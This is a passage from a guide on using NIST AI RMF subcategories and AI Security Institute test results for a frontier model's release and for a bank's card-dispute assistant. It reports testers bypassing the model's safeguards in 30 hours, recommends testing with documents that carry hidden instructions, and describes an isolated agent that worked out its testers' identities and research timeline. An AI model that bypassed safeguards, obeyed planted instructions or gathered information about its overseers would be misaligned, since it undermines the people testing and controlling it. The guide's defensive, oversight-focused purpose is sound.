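| Manage 1.1, whether to proceed | A signed decision to release with extra protections | Chief risk officer | Integral to | A date for reviewing the decision |
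| Manage 1.4, residual risk | A notice to customers | Product and legal teams | Integral to | A total that covers other kinds of harm |
| Manage 4.1, monitoring after release | A plan for alerts, appeals and shutdown | Operations team | Precedes | Logs showing that staff carry out the plan |

Only two of the eleven rows, Measure 1.3 and Measure 2.6, use a cyber score as evidence. The row for Measure 2.3 is empty because a practice network full of hidden flags does not resemble a customer's office network. The score does not belong there even though it comes from the most careful test the developer has run.

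The developer can consult NIST's Playbook for details. NIST will update the Playbook after revising the AI RMF, so the developer should note the date of any page it relies on.

For Measure 1.3, NIST's *Measure* page suggests checking what incentives the testing process gives people to find risks, and whether testers have enough independence, standing and resources. For example, if the head of testing gets a bonus for meeting the release date, the developer should record that as a weakness, and could also tie the bonus to something other than the release date.

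NIST's suggested metrics for Measure 2.7 include "time-to-bypass", the time an attacker needs to get past a protection. The developer requires its safeguards to hold for 100 hours of specialist effort. AISI's testers got past the first version in 30 hours. The developer repaired the weakness, and its own red team then failed to get through in 100 hours. Both results belong in the record, because the second alone would not show that the safeguards had needed repair or that the developer's red team might be less skilled than AISI's testers.

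The check under Measure 2.13 that each task is solvable comes from the AI Security Institute's practice. Its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires people who submit tests to provide evidence that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample, and one from each category if the test has several. They also have to read logs by hand for tool failures and other faults that could make a model look weak.

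The developer has a good reason to check every task, because the model never solved eight of the 40. If two of those were impossible, perhaps because a file was missing, removing them would raise the original score from 60% to 63%, with an interval from 52% to 75%. The lower end would then be above 50%, so the two broken tasks would have hidden a clear result.

Evaluation scores alone don't complete Measure 2.6, because the developer still has to show what risk remains after it adds the protections. NIST suggests continually comparing safety results with the risk tolerance, and timing rehearsals of the incident response. From a rehearsal, the risk committee might learn that staff need six hours to block a criminal's account, a delay that cyber scores can't measure.

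For Manage 1.4, NIST's *Manage* page suggests marking which remaining risks the organisation has accepted, transferred or barely reduced. It also suggests telling the companies that build on a system about its known limits and what they must do to operate it safely. In this case, the developer's notice says the model is good at cyber-attacks, that determined specialists may eventually get past its safeguards, and that customers should not give it access to a live network without further controls.

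### The bank's side

The bank receives that notice. It accesses the model through a cloud company's interface and wants to use it in an assistant for disputed card payments. The assistant would read each customer's description of what happened and either refund the money or refuse. AISI has published the model's 72% cyber score and a short description of the safeguard weakness.

Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers not builders* says that the organisation deploying an AI service remains responsible for how it behaves, even though buyers may take government testing as reassurance. AISI's findings mainly help the bank deal with its supplier.

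| AI RMF subcategory | Published finding | What the bank does with it | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1, policies on third-party risk | AISI got past the first safeguards in 30 hours | Adopts a policy that a supplier's safeguards are never the only control | Whether the supplier will report new weaknesses |
| Map 4.1, risks of components | The model scored 72% on AISI's cyber tasks | Lists the model as a component with strong hacking skills and keeps it off the internal network | Legal and data risks of the cloud service |
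| Manage 3.1, monitoring of third parties | The developer repaired the weakness | Applies its own risk tolerance and asks for evidence of the repair | Whether the repair holds in the bank's own product |
| Manage 3.2, monitoring of pre-trained models | AISI reports on a later version | Reopens the entry and tests the assistant again | Which version the cloud company is running |

For Manage 3.1, NIST also lists warning signs in a supplier, such as an irregular release schedule, thin documentation and poor control of software changes. The bank can check for these without technical access to the model. It can also require the supplier by contract to give notice before replacing the model.

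AISI tested the version of the model that the developer supplied, and the cloud company's version may differ. NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, because one compresses it or allows it less text at a time. An overall score can also miss changes or faults in a provider's set-up. The bank should test through the interface it will use, starting with a few questions whose results the developer has published. A large difference from the published results would be a reason to call the cloud company before going further.

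None of this shows whether the assistant can judge a disputed payment. Measure 2.3 requires the bank to demonstrate this ability in conditions similar to real use. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends test data that reflects the system's actual purpose, and an environment that accurately reproduces its connections to other tools. The environment must also be isolated enough that a test can't affect live services. The bank therefore builds a copy of its payment system that returns realistic answers but can't move money.

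The bank then tests the system on 600 past disputes whose correct outcomes it knows. The customer deserved a refund in 400 and did not in the other 200.

| Correct outcome | Assistant refunds | Assistant refuses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund (400 disputes) | 380 | 20 | 5% |
| Refuse (200 disputes) | 30 | 170 | 15% |

The assistant is right in 550 of the 600 disputes, or about 92%. It helps to record the two types of error separately, as NIST suggests, because the overall figure doesn't show how they differ. Wrong refunds cost the bank money, and it may decide to accept them for small payments. The bank has set a stricter limit of 3% for wrong refusals because they affect people who have already lost money to a criminal.

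The bank can use the developer's three-part rule. The interval around the 5% runs from about 2.9% to 7.1%, which includes the 3% limit, so the bank acts as if the assistant exceeds the limit and doesn't let it refuse claims by itself. An employee reviews every refusal. In the test, that would have meant 190 reviews instead of 600, so the assistant still saves work.

The bank also has to test the arrangement with reviewers, because tired or hurried staff may approve whatever the assistant recommends. On a fresh set of disputes, 4 of 400 deserving customers are still refused after review. The upper end of the interval is about 2.5%, which is within the limit.

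NIST also recommends testing in less than ideal conditions. For the bank, that could mean accounts written in poor English, blurred photographs of receipts, and a customer who describes two payments in one message. The tests should also include documents with hidden instructions. AISI's finding about the safeguards gives the bank reason to expect that some attacks will work, but the bank can't tell from it which ones will.

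### What both organisations need

Neither record would stay current for long without someone responsible for it. The developer's chief risk officer signed the release, so they should hear about any later AISI finding that contradicts it. The bank needs a named owner who reads AISI's publications and has the authority to switch the assistant off. If that job belongs to "the AI team", each member may assume that someone else has dealt with a new report.

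Before using a new finding, the owner needs to know exactly what the old one covered. NAAIMES recommends storing the model version, its provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates, and the settings for running and scoring the model with the logs. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final, so that nobody mistakes a practice run for the result. The bank's configuration includes things the developer never sees, such as the bank's own instructions to the assistant and the systems the bank has connected to it. NIST suggests keeping a database of changes made after release, with the reason for each one and how the organisation made, tested and deployed it.

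Both organisations could build much of this with the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods behind the AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests, which AISI released in June 2026. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides the subject into five layers, and an organisation can adopt one without the others.

| Layer | What it covers | How the two organisations could use it |
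|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Tests that others can repeat and compare across providers | Both write their tests in Inspect and keep its logs |
| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the work | The developer confines an agent that can attack computers, and the bank confines one that can issue refunds |
| Connect | The link to model providers, with auditing and cost control | The bank can check who called which model, and when |
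| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power | The developer limits which staff can open the test tasks |
| Scale | Large computers for running the biggest open-weight models | Neither needs it for this model |

The Isolate layer deserves the most care, given what happened in the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber test in July 2026. In an earlier set of tools for this work, AISI reserved strong isolation through virtual machines for high-risk evaluations and included a protocol for choosing the level of isolation. Containment also has to protect information. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and a timeline of some of its research. A developer that tests an unreleased model should assume that the model can learn similar things about its testers.

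People need access rules too. AISI gives different groups of staff different levels of access, with a named list for each group. It uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment test. In return for protecting the developer's secrets, it wants guarantees that the developer won't log its test questions. It also wants technical discussions with the developer's staff and access to their internal results, which it uses for calibration. Those results could influence AISI's judgement, so it makes sense for AISI to settle its scoring before seeing them. The developer and AISI should agree in writing which findings each may publish and what the developer may tell customers such as the bank.

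All of this has to happen before release. If AISI needs four weeks for a light and a standard test, and the developer wants two weeks to fix the problems they find and one more to check the fixes, AISI must have the model seven weeks before the release date. Few developers will want to leave a finished model unused for that long. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar version. In the invented case this saved three weeks, but the developer then had to run its own test on both versions to show that they were alike. If they had differed by 15 points, the time saved would have been of little use.

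The record should also list the events that require a new test. AISI suggests several: a model overtakes the previous best while still in training, it gains tools or a longer context window, its developer lets customers fine-tune it, or outsiders discover a better way to draw out its abilities or get past its safeguards. Outsiders can make such discoveries without any change to the model, so the risk owner at the developer has to follow outside research as well as the company's own releases.

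The bank should test again when the cloud company changes the model, when the assistant starts to handle a new type of payment, or when reviewers find more wrong refusals than the limit allows. If the bank has to take the assistant out of service, NIST recommends having a backup, keeping the materials for later investigation, and setting criteria for putting the system back into use. The bank's backup is the staff who handled disputes before, if some of them still work there.

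Finally, each organisation needs to decide what to do without a government result. Suppose AISI's score had been late. Part 3 already required extra protections for the developer's original interval, so the developer could have released the model with them and reopened the entry for Manage 1.1 when the score arrived. A late result would matter more if the internal test had cleared the model, because AISI might then find a capability that the developer had no protections for. In that case, the developer could first release the model to a small group of vetted customers.

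If the result is secret, a staff member with clearance can keep a restricted note of the version tested, the date and whether the finding changed the decision. The ordinary record should mention only that the test took place, since a reader could easily mistake any further detail for a pass. If AISI declines to test the model, or a government objects, the developer can hire another assessor and give it the access AISI would have had. That assessor can fill in the row for Measure 1.3. It probably won't have secret intelligence about attackers, so the developer should list this gap in the column for what is still missing.
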